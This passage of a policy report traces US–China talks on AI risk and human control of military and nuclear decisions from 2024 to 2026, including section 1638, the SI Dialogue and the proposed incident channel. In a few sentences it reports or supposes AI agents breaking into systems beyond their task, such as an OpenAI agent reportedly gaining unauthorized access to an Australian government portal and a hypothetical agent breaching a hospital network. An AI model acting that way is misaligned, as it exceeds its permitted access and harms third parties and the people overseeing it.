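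This turned the Posture Review's promise into an instruction to agencies. Officials could waive some of the framework's safety practices for up to a year at a time, but they could not waive its prohibitions. Because of its wording about intent, the prohibition covered an agency that deliberately abolished a human post but not one whose operators gradually stopped questioning the machine. Another part of the framework partly filled this gap by requiring agencies to guard against overreliance on "high-impact" AI, a category that would probably include a nuclear warning system.

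In December, Congress set policy on AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which AGORA reproduces in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section endorses AI as a way to strengthen early warning and strategic communications, but makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, called it the first American policy on AI in NC3, although the Posture Review and the October framework had already addressed the subject.

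Section 1638 and the Lima sentence barely overlap, although Nextgov treated them as the same policy. Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while section 1638 covers what happens after the president decides. Vaddi reads the section as also going beyond earlier American pledges, because it implies that a battlefield commander with delegated authority would have to act in person too. That would restrict weapons that choose their own targets. But the section's "should not" is mild, it sets no penalty, and its policy statement does not require a human to review warnings. In 2026 a Senate committee approved a firmer text, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

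The October rules lasted less than two years. In June 2026 Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly ended the framework's nuclear prohibition. The public text of the replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. The administration had repeated the human-in-the-loop pledge a month earlier. Section 1638 is part of a statute, so a president cannot rescind it by memorandum.

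## The talks and the statement under the Trump administration

Jake Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks but found little interest. The two governments held no official round on AI in 2025. The Lima statement did not depend on further meetings, and neither government publicly withdrew it. By the end of 2026, though, an American official was describing a different, looser understanding about military AI.

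### A year without talks

The Geneva talks had produced little that a new administration would miss. By April 2025 the two countries were in a trade war, each charging tariffs of more than 100 percent on the other's goods. In July the Trump administration published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. Rivalry alone doesn't explain the lack of talks, because the Biden administration had sought safety talks while tightening chip controls, and the Trump administration could have done the same.

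American and Chinese officials returned to Geneva in May 2025, almost exactly a year after the AI meeting, to negotiate a tariff truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. AI later became a subject of official talks again through these three negotiators.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China's readout listed AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. China had presented AI in much the same way after Woodside. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, but not Nvidia's advanced Blackwell line. Neither president announced a new round of AI talks.

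Track 2 dialogues kept some specialists in touch. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists from China and the West met in Shanghai and called for verifiable international "red lines" for AI. Such meetings can develop ideas that officials later use, but the scientists couldn't set up an alert line between governments or promise anything about nuclear weapons.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

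In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, caused alarm. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials in 2024 had found talk of losing control of AI abstract. A model that can break into a bank or a power company is a much more concrete threat, and it is dangerous even if it does exactly what its user wants. Because Mythos was American, Beijing also had reason to want information about advanced models. Washington had to expect that Chinese companies would build something similar.

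This is an inference about motives that neither government has confirmed, though the Los Angeles Times also linked the renewed interest in talks to fear of an AI breakthrough. Several analysts published proposals for what the two governments should discuss.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 for his first meeting with Xi that year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also there, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments formally set up an AI dialogue only when Xi visited Washington in September.

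### The September agreement

By then AI risk had become a subject of public dispute in the United States. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for stricter regulation, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China.

Both governments at first suspected a trick. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Sullivan had said that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as a trap, and Trump was now similarly suspicious of China.

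The trade negotiators met in New York on Sunday, 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a day of economic consultations between He, Bessent and Greer and adds, in one sentence at the end, that they also discussed AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the pre-summit meetings to push for a communication line for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents.

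On 24 September Xi told Trump that the two sides could "continue AI dialogue" and jointly guard against its misuse. The White House announced the results late the next evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its version on 26 September. In both texts, the two governments set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and promise a channel for incidents.

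The two texts differ in small ways. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text calls them the China–US AI Dialogue. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". Both texts mention a "next" exchange, so the governments evidently counted an earlier one, probably the conversation in New York.

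### How the incident channel might work

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an AI agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital network while pursuing an unrelated task, American officials would have to decide quickly whether China had attacked them. A call from Beijing admitting the accident, with technical details the Americans could check, might prevent retaliation.

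The agreement doesn't define a serious incident, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what each side would have to report. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. The announced terms don't make clear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about such a case, in which an American system harmed a third country. By contrast, a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified which events required notification, including any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

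Each government would also have reasons to stay silent. An alert would reveal to a rival that a company had lost control of a system, and perhaps how capable the system was. The government would also need to learn of the incident in time, which depends on what companies tell it. The other side would then have to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, according to the Pentagon.

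Even a channel that worked perfectly would help only after something had gone wrong, and it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Other analysts in the same article expected modest steps at most.

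### Shenzhen and the missing round

On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the SI Dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". This was more specific than anything the governments had published in September and close to what Matt Sheehan had recommended after Woodside.

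EconoTimes, a business news site, reported on 17 November that the talks were still due. Trump and Xi met two days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent described the trip in a television interview on 20 November, and AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a session either.

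By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the promised round of talks had taken place. They may have held it quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, though that was much less substantive than the expert discussion of testing Bessent had described.

The incident channel was at a similar stage, a commitment with no public evidence that anyone could yet use it. Bessent spoke on 10 November of an agreement to establish it, and a week later EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

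### Human control after Lima

The Trump administration kept the American nuclear pledge. Its 2026 national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference repeated the human-in-the-loop commitment from the 2022 policy, which is broader than the Lima sentence. A month later, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, so the administration evidently did not regard dropping Biden's rules as dropping the pledge.

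Xi spoke about human control too, but of AI in general. In Washington he said that AI should develop "always under human control", and he said much the same in Shenzhen. These remarks are weak evidence that Beijing has changed its mind since the Geneva talks, where, by American accounts, Chinese delegates dismissed the danger of losing control. China had already used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, seven months before Geneva. A listener could take the remarks to include nuclear weapons, but Xi did not repeat the Lima sentence in either one.

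Bessent went further in his interview of 20 November, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI be "autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

Bessent's quoted words do not mention nuclear weapons, but the understanding would cover a nuclear strike by implication, since it is a major military action. It would also cover conventional operations, which the Lima sentence does not. It is weaker in another respect, because Bessent spoke of humans being "involved" in decisions that AI makes, while the presidents in Lima affirmed human "control" over a decision. An officer who approves a computer's proposed missile strike after a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

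Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. A drone could not choose by itself to attack a truck if humans must take part in "any" military decision, but it probably could if the rule covers only "major" actions. Later in the interview he again limited the understanding to major operations, which suggests that he meant the narrower version.

The Chinese account of the meeting does not support what Bessent said about military AI. It includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons. Trump was vaguer than Bessent, saying that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The presidents may well have agreed on the military point in conversation, but the Shenzhen understanding falls short of Lima, where both readouts carried the same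 sentence. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Nuclear weapons came up in Shenzhen in a separate three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. The three leaders repeated the long-standing statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). None of the declaration's four points mentions AI or human control.

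The promised dialogue could still become a place to discuss both. Getting all three countries into one discussion would be useful, given how reluctant China and Russia had been. However, the leaders set no date, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". In the Global Times article *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), a Chinese expert called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal remains far smaller than those of the other two. That objection applies to talks on cutting arsenals, but much less to a discussion of false alarms or software in command systems.

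### A revival or a new channel

Xi's word "continue" suggests that China sees the dialogue as the successor to the Geneva talks, although the people and the setting were new.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York and Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department officials | Treasury Secretary |
| Chinese lead | Head of a Foreign Ministry department | Vice-premier in charge of trade talks |
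| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Trade talks, then a state visit |
| Agenda | AI risk and safety, with China adding governance and export controls | Risks and benefits of AI, and warnings about incidents |
| Result | Two readouts and no date for another meeting | A named dialogue, a month for the next exchange and a promised incident channel |

The September texts also refer to establishing a dialogue, and neither mentions resuming the earlier one. The dialogue is better described as a new channel that took over the earlier one's subject.

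The treasury secretary and vice-premier who now lead the talks can get an answer from their presidents far more easily than the officials who met in Geneva could, and they already knew each other from more than a year of tariff negotiations. This probably helps explain why they agreed on a specific project within days, while the Geneva delegations agreed on none.

The talks may have lost some technical expertise. The three officials whom Xinhua named in New York all work on economic policy, whereas the Geneva delegations included technology officials from both countries. Specialists may have accompanied Bessent and He, and agreeing to set up a phone line doesn't take much technical knowledge. But the work Bessent had planned for November, comparing how the two countries test advanced models, requires a lot of it.

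Discussing AI alongside trade also makes it easier to bargain over AI. The Americans had refused such bargaining in 2024, but in 2026 Bessent spoke publicly about both AI safety and chips. The two governments did not visibly trade one for the other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety despite the new restrictions.

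Since Geneva, the United States had begun to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under license, which Biden's rules had not allowed. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. If Chinese leaders expect to need American chips less, they have less reason to make safety talks conditional on getting them.

Chinese scholars welcomed the better mood but were wary of American aims. Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing told Shen and Wang that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Trump said much the same on 20 November, when he spoke of working with China on safeguards and added, "Whoever wins SI wins." Biden had also wanted to manage risks with China while keeping the American advantage. Trump and Xi were due to meet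 again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
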